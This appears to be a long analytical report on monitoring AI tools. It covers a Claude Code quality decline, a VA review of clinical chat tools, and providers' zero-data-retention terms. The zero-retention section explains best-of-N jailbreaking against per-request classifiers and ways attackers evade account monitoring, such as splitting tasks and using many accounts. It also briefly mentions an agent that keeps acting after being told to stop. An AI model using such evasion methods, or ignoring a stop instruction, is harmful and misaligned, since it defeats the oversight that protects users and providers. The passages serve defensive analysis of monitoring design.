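| Claude Code became worse at long programming tasks | Three changes lowered quality, the first on 4 March | Both accounts describe a decline, but with different starting dates |
| Reasoning had shortened by about 67% by late February | Adaptive thinking became the default on 9 February | Anthropic neither disputed the figure nor published its own |
| The decline coincided precisely with the hiding of reasoning text | The hiding changed only the display | The customer's own dates contradict the claim |
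| Server load determined how much Claude reasoned | Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models | The hourly figures do not support the claim |
| Claude began to stop early after 8 March | No specific answer | The script's count is weak, but interruptions rose too |

The fourth claim drew wide public speculation. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company denied that the changes had anything to do with a shortage of computing power. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. A general shortage is compatible with Anthropic's denial and would give the company a reason to prefer shorter reasoning, but it does not show that Claude reasoned less at busy times.

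The confirmed faults explain at most part of Vanik's data. His files end on 1 April, before the prompt change, so they can't show its effects. The caching bug overlapped with only the last week of the files. Interruptions nearly doubled around that week, but the bug may not have affected Vanik, because he ran his sessions from the command line, where the display change suppressed it in most cases.

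The remaining possible explanation is the lower default effort, which applied from 4 March, but reads per edit had already fallen from 6.3 to about 3 by then. Vanik has said that he worked with effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking turned off. If he had done so throughout, neither of Cherny's two changes would explain his results. The analysis does not list the settings for each session, so readers cannot check when he used them.

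The February decline therefore has no confirmed cause. Opus 4.6 arrived during the week of 9 February, just before the sharpest fall, and a new model may read less before it edits. Adaptive thinking began on the same day, and Cherny's reading of the five transcripts gives some reason to suspect it. But Anthropic's explanation of 23 April does not mention adaptive thinking or say what his team found. It is at least plausible that less reasoning produces worse code. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) supports this, though the study is observational.

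### Other explanations for the figures

Vanik's analysis shows that the setting changed a great deal, although Laurenzo described it as a "very consistent, high complexity work environment", according to Claw Times. In February Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. In early March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. Someone supervising ten sessions may interrupt more hastily and give each one vaguer instructions.

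The new way of working may also have affected the read counts. In March, 26% of requests came from *subagents*, helper sessions that Claude starts to research or review part of a task. If subagents did more of the reading, the main session could make fewer reads of its own before editing, even though the research was still being done. It is unclear from the analysis whether its ratio combines activity from the main session and subagents.

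The heavier use distorts the cost figures most. Requests to Anthropic's servers apparently rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, and the analysis attributes part of the rise to the extra sessions. However, the 80-fold figure is unreliable because the February count must be missing much of the month. Vanik typed 5,608 prompts in February, and a prompt normally needs at least one request.

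The missing logs also make the baseline less reliable. Vanik had lost the detailed logs from January, when he did most of his work, and had only summaries. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period, against about 14,900 in the third. Within the first period, Claude read files 21.8 times per edit from Friday 30 January to Sunday 1 February, but 6.3 times per edit the following week. The deleted logs would have shown which figure was typical of January. The decline began before Opus 4.6 was available in Claude Code if it was the higher one, and in mid-February if it was the lower one.

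All the data come from one engineer working on compilers and graphics drivers. According to TechRadar, Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences, but she published none of their logs. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another heavy user, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who found Claude Code sloppy even at maximum effort. Nolan later reported that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, had told Forbes of a 47% drop in code quality, which his team measured by tracking defects, security issues and task completion rates. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, almost the same as the 51% for the older Opus 4.1, but Veracode compared models, not versions of Claude Code.

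Axios raised another possibility, habituation, in which people notice more flaws as a tool's novelty wears off. This could explain the angrier prompts and more frequent interruptions, but it does not explain well why reads per edit fell, because Claude's actions determine that ratio.

The last difficulty is that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis. If the complaint was right, the analysis came from a model that tended to skip research. Some errors look like careless work, such as the totals that disagree. The text also gives 5 p.m. as the hour with the least reasoning, although its table has a lower figure for 7 p.m. It ends with a plea in Claude's voice to have its ability to think restored, which is not evidence. The counts are more reliable than the commentary because anyone with the files could repeat them with a short program.

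### What the logs and the feedback each contributed

Vanik's logs were good evidence that something had changed and roughly when. Anthropic had been looking into complaints since early March but, as in 2025, had difficulty telling them from normal variation. A weekly table of reads per edit avoids that problem because it compares one engineer's sessions with his own earlier ones. The table also shows the decline starting weeks before the first fault that Anthropic later confirmed.

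The logs recorded Claude's actions but not the server's settings, the tests Anthropic was running or the reasoning itself, so they were not enough to identify a cause. The analysis attributed the problem to the one change Vanik could see, the disappearance of the reasoning text.

Cherny could learn more from five sessions than Vanik could from 6,852, because Anthropic could match each transcript to its own record of the effort setting and of whether Claude had reasoned. Anthropic's explanation credited users' /feedback reports and reproducible examples, and did not mention Laurenzo. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judged that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report closely matched the three causes, but that Anthropic had not verified every claim. Her report probably affected Anthropic's priorities, since Cherny answered it publicly within days and Anthropic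 restored high effort a day later. However, Anthropic attributed that decision to feedback from more customers.

This kind of feedback can also expose confidential code. Cherny told users that a /bug report shared only their conversation with the company, not the rest of their code, but a user pointed out that the conversation includes every piece of code Claude has read. For an engineer at a chip maker, that could be a large part of an unreleased product.

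Vanik's analysis proposes a signal that is easier to collect, the rate of events such as interruptions and corrections. Anthropic could track this rate across all its users and investigate when it jumps. Counting key presses does not require anyone to read conversations, and with enough customers the differences between projects would largely average out. A jump might have a harmless cause, however, such as a new type of user. The remedies Anthropic announced in April were broader tests for each prompt change, gradual releases, and more staff using the public version, but they did not include this kind of monitoring.

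A company could calculate these rates from its own engineers' files without sending anything to Anthropic. It would need a baseline from before the fault and a record of each session's version and settings. It would also be collecting data on its engineers' behavior. Vanik chose to publish how often he swore, but an employer that ran the same count on its staff would have a weekly record of how often each engineer swore.

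### Deleted files and hidden reasoning

Claude Code deletes session files after a few weeks unless the user changes a setting, which most users have no reason to do until something goes wrong. By the time a team suspects a decline, the sessions that showed normal behaviour may already be gone. Vanik had enough files from before mid-February to see a decline, but not enough to be sure what was normal.

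The files that remain have also become less informative. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his logs to inspect Claude's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature and no text. Anthropic holds the key to the signature. Its API returns a summary of the reasoning, and customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full version.

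The missing text could have left out what led to an answer. A Hacker News reader quoted Anthropic research which found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Still, several users in the discussion with Cherny said they had read the text to stop Claude when it was heading the wrong way, or to work out afterwards why it had failed. Without it, a customer who sees a bad edit cannot easily tell whether Claude reasoned badly, reasoned briefly or did not reason at all. Vanik's signature method gives an approximate answer, but only while Anthropic keeps sending signatures and does not change how it makes them.

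Other changes are equally hard for customers to see. InfoQ reported complaints that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than users expect, and that only the detailed logging mode shows it. A person watching the screen may notice the weaker work, but one user warned that in an automated process the effect can stay hidden until three tasks later. Another user found that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Anthropic's explanation does not address either complaint.

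Customers who want to be able to repeat Vanik's analysis can copy the session files to their own storage and turn on the detailed logs. They will then also keep a long record of source code, passwords pasted by mistake, and everything their engineers typed.

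## US veterans' hospitals: clinical chat tools whose output could not be traced

Vanik could study Claude's mistakes because his files showed which edits Claude had made. Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had no such record for medical notes. A clinician could ask a chat tool to draft a note, copy the draft into the patient's file and sign it, and nothing in the file would show that AI had written the text. VA had a large system for reporting harm to patients, but could not trace a harmful note to the tool that drafted it.

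### What the Inspector General examined

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), VA's health branch, runs its hospitals and clinics. VA has approved two general-purpose chat tools for staff to use with patient information: VA GPT, which VA built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA is therefore both vendor and customer for VA GPT, and Microsoft's customer for Copilot.

VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), the department's independent watchdog, began a national review of these tools on 14 October 2025. A government shutdown interrupted the work from 20 October to 12 November. The inspectors then found that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. They thought this too serious to hold back until the end of the review, so VA OIG published a short memorandum on 15 January, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).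 The inspectors finished their analysis on 5 February, and VA OIG published the full findings on 11 June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in VHA and in VA's technology office. They also sorted prompts that staff had shared with each other and searched the safety reporting system. They used Copilot Chat themselves to go through transcripts and documents, then checked its output against the originals.

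Neither publication describes interviewing ordinary clinicians or checking medical notes for errors, and neither identifies a patient harmed by a chat tool. The review is good evidence that controls were missing, but it cannot show how many notes were wrong.

### What staff asked the tools to do

VA OIG found no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools for patient care. MeriTalk's *VA Reports 367 AI Use Cases in 2025 as Deployments Expand* counts more than 95,000 VA GPT users, including administrative staff. Some news outlets reported that 15,000 staff were using the chat tools. Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, suggests in *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) that these outlets had added together the active users of two online discussion sites about AI (10,997 and 4,835), a total that does not measure use in patient care.

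The best clue to how staff used the tools for clinical work comes from an application that two VHA employees built so that colleagues could share prompts. It held 135 prompts, and the inspectors classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and 6 for other purposes. Staff chose what to upload, and nobody knows how often colleagues used each prompt, so the figures show what kinds of clinical work people gave the tools but not how much.

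VA did not check the shared prompts or test their output, although a prompt's wording can affect how often a model makes mistakes. The review cites a study, not based on VA data, in which AI-written clinical documentation had a hallucination rate of 1.5% and left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information. The researchers considered 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That works out to about 0.7% for major hallucinations and 0.6% for major omissions. VA's rates could be higher or lower because its staff wrote their own prompts.

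VA staff could give feedback on the larger of the two discussion sites, "VA GPT feedback & discussion", which VA's AI office ran. They posted 1,303 messages and replies there in 90 days. The inspectors treated the messages as a sign of interest in the tools, and the review does not say whether anyone read them for signs of harm. VHA's National Center for Patient Safety, which would have known what to look for, told the inspectors that it had held only one meeting about AI with VHA's digital health office.

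### A wrong dose, from the note to the safety report

An invented case shows where an error can no longer be traced. A doctor tells a veteran who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, to cut his dose from one tablet a day to half a tablet. She pastes a transcript of the visit and his previous note into VA GPT, using a prompt a colleague shared. The draft repeats the old dose. She reads it quickly, copies it into his file and signs it. A month later he phones to check his dose, and a nurse reads him the old one from the signed note. He goes back to a whole tablet and is soon in hospital with internal bleeding.

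| Record | What it contains | What an investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Chat tool's own log, if VA kept one | The doctor's prompt and the faulty draft | A link to the note in the patient's file |
| Patient's file | The wrong dose, above the doctor's signature | A sign that AI drafted the sentence |
| Safety report | A bleed after a medication error | The name of the tool |
| Other safety reports | Thousands of medication errors | A way to pick out those that began with the same tool or prompt |

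VHA staff report errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VHA shares with the military's Defense Health Agency. The hospital's patient safety manager would probably enter the bleed as a medication error. The system's drop-down list of causes had no entry for AI. In 2025 the patient safety centre had asked the Defense Health Agency to add one, but the two reached no formal decision.

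The manager could still mention VA GPT in the report, but only if the doctor remembered using it and said so. The doctor might reasonably think of the mistake as her own, since she signed the note. The patient safety centre's AI lead told the inspectors that a manager might choose a category based on what happened to the patient and never identify the tool's role.

The inspectors searched the reporting system for any mention of AI and found none. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year, so even if staff had named AI in only one report in 10,000, a year's reports would contain about 18 mentions. Either AI contributed to almost none of the reported events, or staff almost never recorded its role. The first explanation is hard to believe if clinicians used the tools as often as VA's enthusiasm suggests, but nothing in the system can show which explanation is correct.

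The conversation might survive. Copilot stores its text in the user's mailbox for as long as the customer's settings allow, but the reviews do not explain what VA GPT keeps. An investigator who suspected a chat tool could search the doctor's conversations for the draft, but this would also expose her questions about other patients. Few investigators would start such a search because of a medication error that looked ordinary.

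The bleed has been noticed and reported, but nobody has linked it to its cause. The hospital may remind the doctor to read her notes more carefully, while the shared prompt stays in the application for other doctors to use. An added instruction to take doses from the latest visit might prevent the next error, but the colleague who wrote the prompt never hears about the bleed.

Labelling AI-drafted text would fix much of this problem. VA could then compare error rates in labelled and unlabelled notes, or find every note that came from a faulty prompt. But clinicians copy and paste the text, so unless VA connects the chat tools to the patient's file, each clinician would have to remember to add the label. A yes-or-no label would also not distinguish a note the doctor had largely rewritten from one she had accepted whole. And it would show managers who used AI and how often, which could discourage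 honest labelling.

### The scribe that VA classed as high-impact

VA already applied stricter rules to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that did much the same job. It listens to a clinic visit and drafts the note. VA classed it as high-impact AI, so it required testing before release, an impact assessment, continued monitoring for harm, staff training, human oversight, a route for appeals, and feedback from users and the public. The inspectors were concerned that VHA used the chat tools without the same protocols, such as a feedback loop and a way to detect patterns of error.

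According to VA, clinicians use the scribe only with the patient's verbal consent, and they review and edit each draft before signing it. Military Times' *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (2026) quotes one veteran who refused because he did not know how the tool was being used, and another who said nobody had ever asked him, though his clinicians may not have used the scribe. The two reviews do not mention doctors asking for similar consent when they paste a patient's visit transcript into VA GPT.

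The classification comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to federal agencies in April 2025. OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to document the required safeguards for such uses, and must stop any use that does not comply. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, but must give written reasons and report the waiver to OMB.

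VA did not classify either chat tool as high-impact. Its AI leaders told VA OIG inspectors that the tools were like search engines and that the user was responsible for the result. The inspectors called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds links to existing pages, while these tools write new text, such as a note from a visit transcript. Most of the shared clinical prompts asked for the same kind of note that the scribe produces.

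OMB's memorandum gives some support to VA's position. A doctor who checks a draft against her own memory of the visit may not be using it as a principal basis for anything, and OMB accepts that AI can play a part in a high-impact process without being high-impact itself. OMB also told agencies to remove needless bureaucracy and let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept risk. One VA leader described the department's approach in almost the same words.

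But OMB also states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so the doctor's signature does not settle the question. OMB wants "trained and accountable agency officials" to accept the risk, and they can weigh it for everyone who uses the tool. A doctor can answer for her own note, but she cannot see whether the same error appears in other doctors' notes.

OMB's rule classifies AI by use, but VA approved two products that staff can use for almost anything. According to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, the department's 2025 inventory lists 367 uses of AI, of which VA judged 215 high-impact. VA listed nothing in the inventory's separate class for uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency has decided are not. This suggests that VA never formally justified exempting the use of chat tools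 to draft clinical notes.

It is also hard to tell how well the stricter rules work. VA's press secretary said in Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026) that the department continuously monitors its high-impact systems. Jon Retzer of Disabled American Veterans told Military Times that the inventory gives little insight into that monitoring. VA does not appear to have published how many errors the scribe makes or how many its monitoring has caught.

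### What the government requires on user feedback

According to a legal summary on Mondaq, M-25-21 requires agencies to collect feedback on high-impact systems from users and the public, and to use it in later decisions about those systems. This requirement did not cover the chat tools because VA had not classed them as high-impact.

A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 11 December 2025), does mention feedback on ordinary chat tools, but for a different purpose. It carries out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be politically neutral.

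When an agency asks for bids, it must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to send feedback on outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough to collect this feedback. By 11 March 2026, agencies also had to set up their own processes for staff to report such outputs.

The warfarin note could arguably count as a breach of the truthfulness principle, but the doctor would have to notice the error and think to report it under a rule against ideological bias. The memorandum does not require the vendor to investigate or reply to reports, or the agency to pass them to its patient safety staff. Agencies need only add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Hickok (2026) criticised this light treatment of these contracts and the reliance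 on vendors to evaluate themselves.

The memorandum applies less directly to VA GPT because VA built it. OMB asks agencies to consider applying the principles to models they develop themselves and, if they do, to document how their developers take account of user feedback. Documenting this would at least give VA staff a reason to read the discussion site.

### Ratings from another hospital

One academic medical centre has published the kind of figures that VA lacks. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) reports on a chat tool built into the centre's electronic health records. The tool logged 74,729 interactions between 1 September 2025 and 11 April 2026. Clinicians could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a comment. They rated 1,196 answers, or 1.6%.

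The log records each query with the clinician's job type and department, the model that answered and the length of the patient record it received, so the researchers could see who was rejecting answers and where. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician who had asked for a timeline of a patient's history called the answer "the worst example I've seen of false information being presented". Another complained that a summary left out a pacemaker, earlier stents and the cardiogenic shock (failure of the heart to pump enough blood) that had brought the patient to hospital.

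A safety team would want to read comments like these, and there are few enough to read them all. In the 19 weeks the researchers used for testing, about 39% of the rated answers in their cleaned data were rejections. If that share held for all 1,196 ratings, the hospital received about 470 rejections in just over seven months, or about two a day.

The ratings miss many problems, however. Resident doctors used the tool often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more, so a fault that mainly affected residents' work could go unreported. Users also don't reject errors they fail to notice, and, as in the heater shop example, a rejection may concern only style.

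The researchers also trained a model to predict whether a clinician would reject an answer, based on the query, the clinician's job, the department and the chat model chosen. They proposed using its predictions to decide when to show a warning or run extra checks. At its most sensitive setting, it caught 167 of 168 rejections but also flagged 248 of the 259 accepted answers. Clinicians would soon ignore warnings that appeared on nearly every answer. At its strictest setting, 22 of its 25 flags were correct, but it missed the other 146 rejections.

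Even so, this hospital could investigate a bad answer far more easily than VA, because a single log records the query, the model and the department. The study does not report whether text a clinician copies into a note keeps any mark of its origin.

### Confidential reports between hospitals

A single hospital may see a particular AI error only once, so somebody has to collect reports from many hospitals to find a pattern. Hospitals, however, may not want to publicise their mistakes. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals including VHA's, and an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), proposed a way to address this problem.

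The Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to record harm and near misses involving AI in their existing incident systems, as they would any other patient safety event. Hospitals could then voluntarily send a "blinded" report, which doesn't identify the hospital or patient, to an independent body so that other hospitals could learn of the error. One such body is a Patient Safety Organization, which is federally listed and receives confidential reports. The guidance also recommends telling vendors about adverse events and persistent errors, which would help with the last of the five steps from event to fix.

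Reporting an AI incident depends on somebody knowing that AI was involved. Without that knowledge, the VA hospital in the example would have reported a medication error, and the independent body would have filed it with the others. The guidance also suggests checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that only help with documentation. But a visit note written as documentation also informs a clinical decision when a nurse later reads out the dose.

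Hospitals have had more places to report since then, all of them optional. The Joint Commission has launched a voluntary certification in responsible AI use, according to the trade magazine 24x7. On 25 August 2026, the patient safety non-profit ECRI (2026) opened its confidential problem-reporting network explicitly to AI errors. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had met an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is small and may over-represent people with something to report. The share who were unsure is still notable, because most respondents' jobs include knowing about such errors.

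### VA's replies and progress since June

VA publicly responded to the January memorandum that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff make all decisions about care. This response identifies who is responsible for errors but does not help anyone find them. Inspector General Cheryl Mason said in WMAR-2 News' *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns* that each clinician was "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report a problem.

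The June review made three recommendations. VHA set April 2027 as the target date for all of them.

| Recommendation | VHA's reply | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Define the permitted clinical uses of chat tools, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks | Agreed in principle | Guidance on testing, monitoring, training and transparency, with penalties for inappropriate use |
| Evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should also apply to chat tools | Agreed | Quality checks before and during clinical use, and an updated list of the tools concerned |
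| Build AI risks into existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report them | Agreed | Changes to the reporting system, and teaching materials |

The plans for penalties and reporting may conflict, because a doctor who could be penalized for misusing VA GPT has a reason not to mention it after a patient bleeds. VA could reduce the conflict by protecting clinicians who report their own use, but it does not say in its published reply whether it will.

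Between the January memorandum and the final review, VA gave the patient safety centre a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI. The centre planned to work with the Defense Health Agency on an AI category for the next update of the reporting system, and to check whether AI contributed to an event when it investigates the causes. It has also written safety information for the launch of new AI products. VA does not appear to have announced that the AI category is in use.

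The officials responsible have also changed. Bureaucracy Times reports that VA's chief technology and AI officer announced his departure in March and that the under secretary who signed VHA's reply resigned effective 6 July.

Meanwhile, VA is using more AI. By June it had given the scribe to all its primary care providers, and it planned to add some specialists over the summer. It has also turned on web search in Copilot Chat, which the tool lacked when the inspectors reviewed it. MeriTalk's *VA Plans New AI Tools to Cut Administrative Burden* reports that on 2 September the acting chief AI officer, Kimberly McManus, announced new general-use AI tools and promised training on them. The remarks MeriTalk quoted did not include a release date, so clinicians may get the new tools months before they get VA's rules on using them for patient notes.

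## Zero data retention: what a model provider can detect when it keeps no conversations

VA lacked records because nobody had planned for them. Other organisations sign zero data retention agreements, like Salesforce's, so that the model provider keeps no copy of their conversations. Banks, hospitals and law firms want these agreements because a provider's staff could read stored text, a thief could steal it and a court could demand it.

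A zero data retention agreement also reduces the customer's protection. The provider has little data to search for abuse, and its engineers have no copy of the exchange to examine after a fault.

### The terms of three services

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days. These can contain prompts, responses and the results of automatic checks. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

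A customer that wants OpenAI to retain less data needs its approval to use one of two controls, *Modified Abuse Monitoring* or zero data retention. Both keep the customer's content out of the logs. Zero data retention also forces off the setting that stores responses for later use, so a developer cannot turn storage on by mistake. The customer can apply either control to the whole organisation or to a single project.

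Anthropic grants zero data retention through its sales team, one organisation at a time, so a second organisation under the same account does not inherit the agreement. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the chat interfaces of the Team and Enterprise plans from zero data retention. Claude Code on the Enterprise plan can have it, but Anthropic has to enable it separately.

The same documentation calls 30 days the "standard" retention setting for a workspace, but also states that Anthropic does not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. This leaves the default unclear, so a customer should check its own workspace setting and contract.

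Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, explained in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that Azure kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days and that OpenAI had no access to them. Customers must apply for modified abuse monitoring to avoid this storage. According to a 2026 answer on Microsoft's support forum, there is no switch for it, and successful applicants typically have a managed enterprise contract.

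| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual retention | Up to 30 days | 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who may read stored text | OpenAI staff, unless the customer's arrangement rules it out | For the most capable models, a few approved reviewers, such as when a system flags the text | Authorised Microsoft staff, for flagged text only (2024 terms) |
| How to get zero data retention | OpenAI's approval | Anthropic's sales team, for each organisation | Application for modified abuse monitoring |
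| After a suspected violation under zero data retention | OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse | Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years | Microsoft notifies the customer, which may lose service if it does not respond |

If Anthropic's automatic systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for two years, even if the customer has zero data retention. For example, if a law firm defending an accused hacker asks Claude to explain the malicious code in the case, a mistaken flag could leave privileged material on Anthropic's servers for those two years.

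When a customer builds software on a model provider's API, the customer decides which rating buttons to add and receives the ratings. The provider learns of a thumbs-down only if the customer passes it on. In Anthropic's own business products, by contrast, a rating sends Anthropic the whole conversation.

### Features that store data anyway

A zero data retention agreement usually covers only certain features, and customers can use others without noticing that they aren't covered. For example, a hospital with such an agreement might send Claude 10,000 discharge letters overnight for summarising, using batch processing, which is cheaper than sending the letters one by one. The request goes through, and Anthropic keeps batch data for 29 days, but the hospital may believe that Anthropic discarded the letters by morning.

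Other features also fall outside zero data retention. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and it can keep data from code that Claude runs on its servers for up to 30 days. OpenAI's exclusions include files, batches, fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's examples) and stored conversations. When an AI agent calls an outside service, that service applies its own retention rules.

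Anthropic has a stricter arrangement for organisations that handle American health records under HIPAA, in which requests for most excluded features return an error. The arrangement does not promise immediate deletion, but the hospital would have found out about the batch job on the first night.

### What a check on one request misses

Providers can still check each request as they answer it, without storing anything. For example, a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) can block a request for help with a weapon. *Covered Models* confirms that Anthropic's real-time classifiers still run on all traffic when a customer has zero data retention. However, the provider can no longer compare a request with others.

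Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each version had a 1% chance, 300 versions would give the attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A check that examines each prompt separately would block nearly all of them but probably still let at least one through, even though the attack would be obvious from all 300 together.

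A provider could catch a crude version of this attack without keeping text, by counting each account's blocked requests. The attacker could avoid this by using many accounts or dividing a harmful task into harmless steps. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, describes an operation Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which attackers targeted about 50 organisations, divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

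Stolen accounts are also hard to detect. If a thief uses a company's credentials to write phishing emails, each request may look like ordinary marketing work, so a monitor would need to compare it with the company's usual traffic. Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions a system that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. Detecting this requires access to both the instruction and the later actions.

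Zero data retention hampers later investigation most. Suppose an accountant's colleague uses an agent that deletes a folder of invoices, and the accountant notices 20 days later. Under standard retention the provider might still have the session, but under zero data retention the customer's own log is the only copy. If the customer kept no log, nobody can establish what the colleague asked for. Anthropic's engineers, who had trouble finding examples of the August 2025 faults, would have had none from customers with zero data retention.

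It is hard to say how much misuse goes undetected as a result. Microsoft warned in 2025 that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, but gave no figure. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many cases it found through stored conversations after single-request checks had missed them. Both have a commercial interest in how customers see the trade-off, though those interests have differed.

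Even a provider that stores conversations for 30 days can detect only some patterns. If an attacker sent one probing question a month, the provider would never hold two of them at once. Abuse monitoring also looks for misuse, so it would miss the heater shop's wrong returns period or the veteran's wrong warfarin dose however long the provider kept the text.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models

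On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default for its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It calls such models *Covered Models* and has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each. It requires customers to accept 30-day storage of prompts and answers on every platform that sells these models. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the stored data stays with the cloud company.

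Customers with existing agreements could keep zero data retention for other Claude models and open a separate workspace for the new ones. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example after an automatic flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

The rule was unpopular. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic's admission that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. In August OpenAI announced a way to keep offering zero data retention, and Axios contrasted the two companies' policies in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

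On 1 September Anthropic announced its own alternative, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. In the meantime it let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention, but only for their internal business applications. It opened the new system as a public beta on 23 November.

The companies differ less than they first appear to, because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after written notice. It may then keep the content in encrypted logs that its staff do not read. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

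### Monitoring data that the customer stores

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards leaves the conversations with the customer and sends the monitoring software to them. A request from a bank would go through these steps:

1. Claude answers, and the system writes an encrypted safety record to the bank's own cloud storage. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning.
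2. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored records. It looks for patterns across a rolling period, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or signs of stolen credentials.
3. If it finds one, it opens a *Safety Case*, which gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the suspicious transcripts, without their text.
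4. The bank's security staff investigate and report back. Anthropic also gets an alert, but not the conversations.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that regulated firms wanted their own staff to do the human review, because those staff are already cleared to see privileged or unpublished information. This also makes the review more accurate, because a bank's security team can find out in minutes whether a colleague was testing the bank's defences, while Anthropic would have to guess.

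The bank would still be wise to keep an ordinary log, because OpenAI expects its customers to investigate alerts with information from their own systems. Exame reports that the customer's staff cannot directly read the sealed records, while Abdullahi reports that security teams review the flagged transcripts. Both reports can be true if staff can open a flagged transcript another way or match its identifier to their own log.

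OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, works similarly. The customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert, and the customer can share more if it wants to appeal.

Both designs depend heavily on the customer. If an employee or a thief is misusing the account, the customer wants to know and will probably investigate. If the customer is the attacker, the detailed alert goes to the attacker. The provider can still act on the category alone, but it must decide whether to suspend a paying client without seeing any evidence. Customers must also trust the scanning software, which has to decrypt the records somewhere to read them. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing *private inference*, which would hide the text from OpenAI even while the model processes it.

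On Anthropic's own platform, the new system so far covers requests through the main Messages API, and the exclusions for files, batches and hosted agents still apply.

### Exporting logs, and what the exports leave out

A customer that wants its own record has to collect it. Software built on an API can save each prompt and answer as it passes through. The customer needs an export interface to collect conversations from staff who use the provider's own apps.

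Anthropic's is the Compliance API, and each type of record in it has its own lifespan:

| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Activity feed | 6 years |
| Chats, files and projects in claude.ai | The organisation's own setting, unless the user deletes them sooner |
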